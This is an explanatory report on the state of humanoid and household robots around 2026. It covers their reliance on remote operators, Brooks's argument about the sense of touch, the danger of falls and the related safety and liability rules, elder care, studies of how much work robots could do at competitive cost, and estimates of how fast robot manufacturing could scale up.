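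In the meantime, companies can use people to cover the failures. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes robots that pack real orders for the company Ultra. In one full shift, they worked with 96.4% autonomy, and remote staff stepped in when the model got stuck. If that figure is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A San Francisco laundromat uses folding robots with similar remote help. These robots repeat one job in one place, so their results don't carry over to homes.

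The household-robot company 1X plans to offer its customers the same kind of help. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), owners of its NEO robot can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This could make an unreliable robot useful much sooner, but a stranger can sometimes see into the home, and the owner has to plan ahead for chores that would otherwise take a few minutes.

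### Brooks's argument about touch

More data and practice might not be enough if the data lack something essential. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that this is the problem with humanoids. He starts from the companies' own reason for building them, which is that a human-shaped robot could step into people's jobs without anyone rearranging the work. To do that, its hands would have to be about as capable as human hands.

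Human hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the tiny vibrations when an object starts to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

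Video records none of this, yet Figure's plan centers on video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns over 100,000 homes, to build a huge dataset for training humanoids. It also reports that a robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. Tesla has also turned to video recorded by workers wearing cameras.

Companies tend to answer that learning from vast amounts of data worked for speech, images and language. Brooks replies that engineers had first worked out how to capture and prepare the right signals. For speech recognition, engineers usually cut the sound into overlapping pieces of around 25 milliseconds and separate each piece into frequency bands, instead of using raw microphone readings. This method builds on decades of telephone company research into what a listener needs to hear. Image recognition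 relied on networks whose structure was inspired by animal visual systems, and language models start from text divided into common pieces of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because most learned controllers turn the latest sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

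### What robots can do without touch

One reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she can't do everything other people can with their hands, such as reaching into a bag without looking and picking out the right object. Factory workers and nurses do similar tasks all day.

Language models provide a better objection. Sceptics long argued that a machine could never master language from text alone, without seeing or feeling the things that words refer to, and they were largely wrong, so perhaps enough video will be enough for hands. An important difference is that video doesn't contain the forces a robot has to produce, whereas a language model learns from text, which is also what it produces.

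Brooks's account of the earlier successes may overstate the importance of careful preparation, because many image models since about 2020 have worked well without most of the built-in structure he describes. But those models still start from pixels, which contain what a person needs to recognise a cat. His argument about missing signals is therefore much stronger than his argument about how engineers prepare the signals they have.

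Robots have also done a surprising amount with cameras and simple grippers. π0.7, for example, makes espresso and builds boxes without touch data. Physical Intelligence argued in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even simple tasks in new places, rather than dexterity. If so, cheap two-fingered robots could do a lot of work long before anyone builds a good artificial hand.

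Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, explains that folding towels needs little force and a precision of only one to three centimetres, and that a camera can see whether the grip is good. Much the same is true of picking up toys and pulling a duvet straight, so Helix 2.5 could reach 99.9% on all three of Figure's chores without refuting Brooks. Holson's own suggestions would be better tests. They include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fastening a button, and having the robot clean peanut butter off its own hand.

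Touch sensing is improving as well. Figure 03 has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a small coin. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that the network receives these sensors' readings along with camera images, so the robots no longer work by sight alone. The sensors are impressively sensitive, but a human fingertip, with a thousand receptors, also detects where the pressure is, which way the skin is stretching and whether the object is slipping.

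Gathering touch data on a large scale is harder than fitting sensors. People contribute to Index by filming themselves, but video does not record what they feel. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have instead attached a robot hand to a glove, so that it moves in parallel with the wearer's hand, about ten centimetres away. The robot hand's sensors record each touch, while the wearer feels some of the resistance in the joints. The data are much richer than video, but each person recording needs a robot hand, which brings back the expense of teleoperation.

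The evidence so far supports Brooks on what video lacks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on contact tasks when it received force measurements. The evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that today's humanoids can't become dexterous, since companies can change the sensors and the data without starting over. For the next several years, household robots will probably be best at chores in which a camera can capture everything that matters.

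### When a walking robot falls

A robot that handles objects well can still be dangerous if it falls. Human tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next, but most humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors. When a robot starts to tip over, the motors quickly put in a lot of energy, which the legs normally get rid of by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its hard metal legs may swing freely with that energy and hit anyone nearby.

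Small humanoids can be a misleading guide to the safety of larger ones. If a robot's dimensions all grow by a factor s, its volume and mass grow by s³. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall needs about 8 times as much energy to correct its balance. The true factor may be higher, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by s², so a larger robot needs proportionally thicker legs.

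The energy of a fall grows even faster. It is roughly m × g × h, where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and h is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling every length makes the robot eight times as heavy and doubles the height of its centre of mass, so the energy is 16 times as great. Figure 03 is 173 cm tall and weighs 61 kg. If its centre of mass is about 85 cm up, a fall would release around 500 joules, like a 10 kg weight dropped from five metres. A half-sized copy would release about 30 joules. If the full-sized robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 26 kilometres an hour. Figure 03's soft covering would spread the blow but not remove the energy.

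Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. He once stood too close to Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell, and has not gone near a walking one since. Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but it can make a walking robot collapse. A wheeled base avoids most of this danger but can't climb stairs.

### Standards and liability

Factories can deal with the danger by keeping people away from robots, but a family can't do that in a kitchen. When BMW tested Figure's previous humanoid at its plant in South Carolina, it put up extra barriers and partitions around the robot, which moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours.

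Someone apparently from Agility replied to Brooks's essay that work was under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids, and that a robot able to leave its enclosure in industrial settings was about 24 months away. By September 2026, Koetsier was reporting that Agility had launched a new model, Digit 5, with "no more safety cages". That is quick progress if customers and regulators accept it. But factory workers are adults, and their employers can train them to keep their distance.

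The rules for homes are less developed. The International Organization for Standardization has had a standard for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, since 2014, but it predates the use of large neural networks to control such machines. The organization has also been working on a standard for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright. Testing a learned controller is difficult under any standard, because engineers can't list in advance everything it might do, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour.

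Liability is also complicated, because when a robot knocks someone over and injures them, the cause could be a motor, another company's AI model, a remote operator's mistake or the owner's loose rug. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive makes claims somewhat easier by treating software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it too hard to prove. The rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. In the United States, injured people mostly rely on each state's general product-liability law.

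### Care of the elderly

Supporters of household robots promise help for ageing populations more often than almost any other social benefit, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Salvador describes a 2025 review in the journal *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies of robots that gave older people emotional support or helped them communicate, do physical tasks or manage their health. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about safety and ease of use. But the review covered many kinds of robots, so it does not show that a humanoid can safely look after anyone.

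Much care work involves touching people. Carers help residents stand up, wash, use the toilet and get in and out of bed, and residents lean on them. A robot that people should keep three metres away from can't do any of this. Strength is another limit, since Figure 03 can carry at most 20 kg, less than a third of a typical adult's weight. Carers also need the sense of touch that Brooks describes, to feel when a grip hurts or when somebody is about to lose their footing.

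Fetching and carrying are much closer to what robots can already do, and Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home where humanoids mostly do jobs of this kind. A robot that succeeded 95% of the time could be useful there because staff would be on hand to pick up a dropped towel. It could move on wheels, since most care homes have level floors and lifts.

An older person living alone may need a robot's help more but can do less when it fails. One reader of Brooks's essay, from a household of two people aged 72 and 62, wrote that their small wheeled robot needs rescuing almost every week. Someone who can't bend down to free a small robot would also be unable to lift a fallen 61 kg humanoid. Care homes therefore seem likely to benefit years before frail people living alone, and the first benefit will probably be that residents get more time with human carers.

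## What a robot's hour of work costs

A robot that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. Anthropic's September 2026 study *What work can robots do?* estimates that today's robots could do 34% of all work in the American economy, measured by working time, but only 0.3% for less than people cost. If both figures are roughly right, price limits the use of robots much more than skill does, and their effect by 2041 depends heavily on how fast the price falls.

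### How the study works

The study covers about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 occupations, taken from O*NET, an American government database of what people do at work. Claude, Anthropic's own language model, estimated how long people spend on each task. It then rated each task on a four-step scale, according to where today's robots can do it: nowhere; only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line; in a fairly orderly place that people also use, such as a warehouse; or in an unstructured place, such as a city street.

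Physical tasks fill 46% of working time, and robots can do 74% of that in at least one kind of setting, according to the study's figures in Choi (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* ("Robots can do 74% of physical tasks, but only 0.3% of work more cheaply than people"). That is 34% of all working time (0.46 × 0.74). But in unstructured settings robots can do only about 1% of all work, so for nearly everything else someone would first have to adapt the workplace to them.

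The study also defines robots broadly enough to include automatic car washes, according to InternetUA (2026), *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* ("Robots can already do three-quarters of physical work in the US"). Car washes don't need recent AI, so robots could have done part of the 34% long before it was developed.

The other 54% of working time is mostly mental or social work. If the tasks robots and language models can do overlap little, language models account for about 46 percentage points of the 80% of work that the two can do between them, or 85% of the non-physical work. The remaining 20% would be about 12 points of physical work that is too hard for robots and 8 points of other work, much of it highly interpersonal.

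The study added up the price of the robot, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, then compared the yearly total for doing one person's work with the cost of employing that person (Nakamura 2026, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, "Can robots work more cheaply than people?"). The 0.3% of work that robots can do more cheaply is equivalent to the jobs of nearly half a million of America's roughly 160 million workers.

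Packing is one of the few occupations where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97% of it. Welding shows why other occupations are so expensive to automate. Robots have welded for decades, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

### Who is most exposed

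Taxi drivers and warehouse packers are among the workers most exposed to robots, while robots can do little of the work of nurses and general repairers, even in highly controlled places. The low pay of the most exposed workers makes it harder for robot makers to profit, because a robot that replaces a $20-an-hour packer saves half as much in wages as one that replaces a $40-an-hour electrician.

The study compares wages and employment back to 1977, but this comparison alone can't show that robots caused the larger falls in exposed jobs. Factory jobs, for example, are highly exposed but also suffered from Chinese competition. Exposure also doesn't reliably predict job losses. According to an earlier Anthropic study of AI and the labour market, most of the jobs economists had once identified as easy to move abroad kept growing.

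Robots' abilities have grown slowly by the study's measure. Each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. At that rate, they could do 81% of physical work by 2041, up from 74%, which would raise the share of all working time they could cover by only about three percentage points.

Extended backwards, the same rate implies that robots could already do about 30% of physical work in 1977, which is odd because factories had very few robots then. Perhaps progress was faster in some decades than in others. "Can do" may also be a generous term for tasks that a machine could have done only in a specially built room at enormous expense.

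### Can an AI rate robots?

Claude made most of the study's judgements, including those about working times, robots' abilities and costs, and nobody measured the figures in workplaces. Claude sometimes inferred a robot's ability from a similar task. A language model learns about robots largely from what people write about them, which includes a lot of marketing. A successful demonstration may count as an ability even if the robot often fails. Helix 2.5, for example, can make a bed in an unfamiliar home but failed in a third of its attempts.

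A separate study used a different method. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, divided robotics into 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over ground. A small language model rated how closely each was related to each of 52 human abilities, such as finger dexterity. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, answering variously as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. The researchers averaged the ratings, checked them against a survey of people, and calculated each occupation's exposure:

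exposure = sum of (ability's relatedness to robotics × weight) / sum of weights

The weight of an ability is its importance in the occupation multiplied by the level of it that the occupation requires.

The two studies broadly agree. In Sartor and colleagues' study, truck drivers and forklift operators rank in the top ten for exposure, university teachers rank near the bottom, and low-wage work is more exposed. However, people who sew by hand rank even higher than truck drivers, and airline pilots rank 14th of 774 occupations, because the index measures how closely an occupation's abilities resemble those that robotics is meant to provide, whether or not a robot can do the job. Sartor and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper bound. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since both studies rely on language models that probably learned from much of the same text.

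Neither method is a good check on the 0.3%, because Sartor and colleagues leave out cost and few companies publish what their robots cost to use. But the study's own figures show how much an error would matter. According to Choi, a 20% fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share from 0.3% to 0.8%. So if Claude's cost estimates were a quarter too high, the true share could be almost three times the published one. The share would reach 10% only if the estimates were more than three times too high. The 0.3% could easily be wrong, but there is probably still a gap between what robots can do and what they can do cheaply.

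A more basic reason for the low share is that companies tend to stop paying people to do a task once a robot can do it more cheaply, so the task gradually disappears from people's working time. Few people still weld car bodies on assembly lines, so that work adds little to the 0.3%. The figure mostly measures work that companies could profitably automate but haven't yet, and it would be small even if robots had already transformed the economy.

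### Forty years, or fifteen

The study estimates that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, by about 3% a year, it will take 40 years for 10% of work to become cost-competitive. After 40 such years, prices would be 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of today's. The time needed to reach that level depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in price | Price in 2041, compared with 2026 | Time until price is 30% of today's |
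|---|---|---|
| 3% | 63% | 40 years |
| 5% | 46% | 24 years |
| 8% | 29% | 15 years |
| 10% | 21% | 12 years |

The cost-competitive share in 2041 depends heavily on the annual rate. A rough interpolation between the study's figures gives a share of about 1.5% if the rate is 3%, and about 10%, or the work of some 16 million Americans, if it is 8%.

Recent prices have fallen much faster than either rate. The average cost of a Chinese humanoid fell 72% in two years, slightly more than the study's projection for 40 years of the old trend. In June 2026, the Chinese state newspaper's website reported that robot prices were well below those of a year earlier (People's Daily Online, 2026, *スマホより安いロボットも！ロボット価格が大幅低下*, "Some robots are cheaper than a smartphone"). But a robot that costs less than a phone is presumably small and can't do much of anyone's job. An average price can also fall because makers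 sell more small models or accept losses to win customers. The relevant price is that of the same useful work, which has probably fallen much less.

The machine's price is also only part of the cost. If services still make up two-thirds of the total, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, even a free robot would cut the total by only a third, short of the 70% required. Sartor and colleagues likewise treat the cost and time of deployment as major barriers compared with the price of hardware. The total will fall quickly only if robots become much easier to set up, and better AI could help with this more than cheaper motors could.

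The 40-year estimate also holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose 1% a year faster than other prices, the wait would shrink to about 30 years, since each hour of labour saved would be worth more. Companies could also redesign jobs around what robots do well. For example, a welding shop might use smaller parts that a cheap arm could lift, avoiding some of the expense of automating a welder's other tasks.

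Faster robots would help even more. A robot that does twice as much in an hour halves the cost of the work, even if its price stays the same. If robots did 5% more work per hour each year, and prices kept falling 3% a year, the wait would be about 15 years instead of 40. Such gains seem quite possible, since most learning robots are still slow. According to Nakamura, the study includes a scenario with faster progress and a caveat that mass production and better abilities could close the gap sooner. The 40-year figure extends the old price trend, so it is a useful baseline but would be a poor forecast if AI changes what robots can do.

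### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is far more optimistic about costs. In an AI Frontiers article, he calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. He considers that price realistic because humanoids and cars use similar kinds of parts. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

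A $30,000 robot that replaces labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. This assumes that the robot replaces 168 hours of human work every week, about as much as four full-time employees do. It also assumes that the robot works as fast as they do, with no setup costs, repairs or supervision.

The table below adds these complications one at a time. All the added figures are illustrative assumptions. Integration, the work of fitting the robot into a workplace, costs $60,000, based on the two-to-one ratio of services to hardware in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. A supervisor costs $30 an hour, and the totals exclude interest.

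| Assumption added | Value of labour replaced per year | Running costs per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's original sum | $263,000 | none | 6 weeks |
| The robot works at half human speed | $131,000 | none | 12 weeks |
| It is out of action a quarter of the time | $99,000 | none | 16 weeks |
| Integration costs $60,000 | $99,000 | none | 11 months |
| Maintenance and electricity cost $6,000 a year | $99,000 | $6,000 | 12 months |
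| One person supervises every ten robots | $99,000 | $26,000 | 15 months |
| The robot works one shift, 2,000 hours a year | $30,000 | $12,000 | 5 years |

The first five complications make the payback period ten times as long, but at 15 months the robot is still an excellent investment. Over a five-year life, it would do the equivalent of an hour of human work for about $13. So slow movement, repairs and expensive installation don't explain why Anthropic finds robots competitive for so little work.

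How much human work one robot can take over matters much more. Suppose a robot can do only one task, which takes up a quarter of a worker's time, or 500 hours a year. At half the worker's speed, the robot needs 1,000 hours. It saves $15,000 of labour a year, but maintenance and supervision cost $9,000, so it would take 15 years to recover the $90,000 spent on buying and installing it. The welder's case is similar, because the employer has to pay for several machines that each do part of the job and stand idle the rest of the time.

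Supervision can also make robots uneconomic. If a human worker costs $30 an hour, a robot working at half human speed does $15 worth of work an hour. If every two robots need one supervisor, also paid $30 an hour, supervision costs $15 per robot hour, so the robots can't pay for themselves whatever their purchase price.

Binder's calculation therefore depends on robots that can do almost any part of a job and rarely need help. He says so, since his article asks what would happen after AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. He uses cheap robot labour as one step in an argument that an automated economy could double its output about once a year. Anthropic calculates the cost of the robots that exist now. Both could be right about the machines they have in mind. They differ in whether one machine can do a wide range of work without supervision, which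 depends more on better AI than on cheaper hardware.

### From $2 to $35 an hour

Published estimates of what a robot costs per hour range from $2 to more than $35. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Navin Chaddha and Mark Minevich, 2026) attributes much of the difference to what each estimate includes. The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers electricity, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, while reports from early industrial deployments give more than $35.

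All of these sources have commercial interests in automation. Consultancies sell advice to companies that are considering it, and investment banks can earn fees when robot makers raise money. Chaddha runs the venture capital firm Mayfield, and the column recommends that start-ups sell "labor as a service", where customers pay for completed work rather than for a machine. This could suit a factory that doesn't know how busy its robots will be, but it mostly moves the risk of idle robots to the seller without making the work cheaper.

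The number of hours a robot works can affect its hourly cost as much as its price does. In the column's example, a $90,000 robot that lasts five years and works 2,000 hours a year costs $9 an hour for the hardware, and perhaps $12 with maintenance and other expenses. If it has only 1,000 hours of work a year, the hardware alone costs $18 an hour.

A robot may also do less work in an hour than a person. JPMorgan estimates that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which would raise its figure of $10 to $12 an hour to $20 to $24 for the same amount of work. That is still below the $30 that Agility Robotics uses for the full hourly cost of an American worker, but it leaves little margin for unexpected problems.

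The most informative figures are probably Agility's own, which it had to file with the American securities regulator as it prepared to go public through a merger. The company expects its next robot to cost about $400,000 over a five-year life. That is $40 an hour with one shift a day (2,000 hours a year), or $20 with two. The robot becomes cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour at about 2,700 hours a year (400,000 / 5 / 30).

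Agility had a strong incentive to make its robot look cheap. It had sales of only $1.78 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million, so it needed investors to believe in future profits. Yet its estimate of the lifetime cost is more than 13 times Binder's price for a robot. The two aren't quite comparable, since Agility's figure seems to include much more than the hardware, but a customer has to pay for those other things too.

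Agility's break-even point also assumes that the robot does as much in an hour as a person. At half that rate, it would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year, or over 100 a week, to be cheaper. Few workplaces need the same physical task done for that many hours. Large warehouses and some factories do, which helps explain why they are the first customers and why packing is already competitive in Anthropic's study. A small workshop that needs parts moved for three hours a day would pay far more per useful hour for the same robot.

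Homes have even less work for a robot, but a low enough price could still make one worth buying. If a humanoid sold for Tesla's target of $20,000, lasted five years and saved its owner an hour of housework a day, it would cost about $11 for each hour saved, before repairs and remote help. Many families would pay that. But saving an hour of unpaid housework adds nothing to GDP unless somebody uses the hour for paid work.

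## How fast robots can be manufactured and put to work

An AI company can give millions of people a new language model within days, but manufacturers have to build each robot from motors, gears and metal. Even if robots soon became good and cheap enough for most physical work, the speed of manufacturing would limit how much of it they did by 2041. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate this limit in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI.

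They start with what the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, the world would make about 75 million in 2031, roughly equal to its current annual car production. Denain and Rivière have little confidence in this trend, because very small numbers are easy to double and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the figure for quadrupeds more, since companies buy those for inspection and security. Chinese firms now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American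 company Boston Dynamics charges for its own.

### If everyone suddenly wanted robots

Demand for robots would rise sharply if they learned to do most manual work. To see how quickly industry can respond, Denain and Rivière looked at products that governments or armies suddenly needed in huge numbers. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock.

| Product | Before | After |
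|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the growth factor after the shock was 1.4 to 2.2 times the factor before it. They apply this range to a hypothetical shock at the end of 2027, when they assume humanoid output will have reached 200,000 a year and be doubling every nine months. At that rate, output grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, each year. The shock would raise this factor to between 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 and 2.5 × 2.2 = 5.5. Three years later, output would be between 200,000 × 3.5³ (about 9 million a year)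 and 200,000 × 5.5³ (about 33 million), which they round to 10 to 30 million.

A shock might not speed up an industry that was already growing this fast. Drones are the product in the table most like a robot, and their growth factor rose by only 1.2 times. Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks. But a machine that replaced manual labour cheaply would attract far more private money than any of these products did.

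### Factories and gearboxes

Output can't rise much until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a well-funded robot factory in China would take six to nine months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

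Factory space and staff seem less of a problem. One estimate is that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. This assumes that factories make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, based on a cautious reading of Agility's target for its own plant. As a rough check, a factory that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in September 2026 is meant to make 10,000 robots a year on 14,000 square metres, or about 0.07 per square foot. At that density, ten million robots a year would need 14 square kilometres of factory, which is not much for an industry of that size.

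Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer is the precision gearbox that trades the speed for force. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 of them. The fairly simple humanoid in Epoch's parts list needs six planetary reducers, which go in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year:

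3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Strain wave reducers are the compact type of gear reducer used in robots' wrists and fingers. Factories worldwide make about 12 million of them a year, enough for a million humanoids.

These figures assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, but industrial arms need them too, so the real ceiling is lower. Better hands could lower it further. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. If other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, though robots that move boxes don't need such hands.

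Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips, because they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible with one. Other parts would then limit production. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise angle sensors are enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and current supplies of servo motors are enough for about 4.5 million. The true limits may be higher, since many makers don't publish their output. Making ten million humanoids a year would therefore require expanding several specialised industries at once.

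Taking both factories and parts into account, Denain and Rivière conclude that producing humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 "seems clearly achievable" after a shock in late 2027. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their central estimate for quadrupeds, which need fewer small reducers, is 8 to 15 million.

The study gives no probability that such a shock will happen. Late 2027 looks early for a robot that can do most manual work, given the evidence from homes and warehouses. The study also excludes two factors that could make growth faster, which are robots helping to build more robots and superintelligent AI directing the expansion. It covers only production, so customers would need additional time to rearrange their workplaces and install the machines.

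### What happened in 2026

Humanoid production has so far stayed close to the trend that Denain and Rivière distrusted. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter"). More than 16,000 of those shipped in the third quarter, about as many as in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. Doubling every six months would have quadrupled shipments, so the doubling time would have lengthened to about seven months.

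Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100, Counterpoint's count of over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000. The counts may differ partly because of disagreement over what qualifies as a humanoid, since some of these machines have two arms on a wheeled base. But the firms that give a growth rate report that shipments rose roughly four- or fivefold in a year.

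Market analysts expect growth to slow a lot. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and a Morgan Stanley forecast cited by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) gives 446,000 for China alone. Going from about 54,000 in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030 would mean doubling about every 15 months. That forecast assumes humanoids gain customers gradually, without the sudden increase in usefulness that Epoch's scenario requires.

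### Who buys humanoids, and what for

Most humanoids are still sold for entertainment, research and the production of training data, which together made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors and running unstaffed pharmacies, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000 humanoids in those six months. At the 2025 rate, factories would have installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same period. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places.

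By another count, which TechNode (2026) reports, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same half-year, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two counts could both be right if "commercial" includes robots that people rent to dance at events. AgiBot, the largest maker, does well in China's rental market for performances.

This demand may not last. A theme park needs a limited number of robots, and a centre that records training data might stop buying once it has enough data or finds that handheld grippers are cheaper. Industrial sales are a better sign of economic value, and they are growing from a small base. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

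### China's advantage

The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. TechNode puts all Chinese makers' share at more than 97%. IDC's figure for China is lower, at 78%, possibly because IDC counted robots by where they went and not by who made them. In 2025 the American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

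State support explains some of this lead, but the supply of parts may matter more in the long run. In China, the makers of reducers and motors, the companies that assemble robots and many of their customers are in the same industrial regions, so an engineer can try a new part within days. Chinese reducer makers also accept lower profits than the Japanese firms that used to dominate the market, much as happened with solar panels and batteries. Unitree is already profitable, with a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

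The lack of suppliers is a serious handicap for American companies. Elon Musk told investors that "there is no supply chain" for Tesla's humanoid, so the company has had to create one or make the parts itself, according to a transcript from AllMind. If demand surged soon, China could probably respond a year or more before the West, which would affect industrial power as well as sales.

### Three attempts to put humanoids to work

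GXO, an American logistics company, is adopting humanoid robots cautiously. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes its agreement with Apptronik, a robot maker it has worked with since 2024. Trials of Apptronik's Apollo humanoid will start in 2027 and cover picking, packing, sorting and moving containers. Each use has to meet agreed productivity and safety targets. If the trials go well, the companies intend to begin deployment in North America in late 2027 and reach up to 1,000 robots over four years. That is 0.1% of Amazon's robot fleet, so even complete success would have little effect on the economy by 2030. Success would be much more valuable as evidence that humanoids are worth their cost, because GXO would presumably stop using them if they weren't.

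UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, is designed to finish a robot every ten minutes, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) ("UBTECH opens its smart super-factory for humanoid robots"). Wheeled robots bring parts to the workstations, automatic screwdrivers fit more than 2,000 fasteners, and each finished robot then runs for over four hours as a test. So far UBTECH has confirmed the ten-minute pace mainly in simulation. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, less than one full-time shift for a year, so the factory could in principle make several times that many a year.

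UBTECH would have to find buyers for them. According to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026), it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. The new factory would make that many in about five weeks at its planned rate. Sales are rising, and the company has raised its 2026 target for its main industrial series to 5,000. But a joint venture it announced in October aims to sell 10,000 by 2030, which is only one year's output at the factory's planned rate.

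Low productivity probably explains why demand lags behind manufacturing capacity. UBTECH has said its robot is 30% to 50% as productive as a person. At 40%, it would have to work 20 hours to match a person's eight-hour shift, so most employers would need two or three robots to replace one worker. Le Fil Robotique also cites an assessment that a fixed arm is still cheaper for most factories, since it is faster and more reliable at a single task and doesn't have to balance. No humanoid yet moves on its own among dozens of different workstations, although that flexibility is the main reason to buy one.

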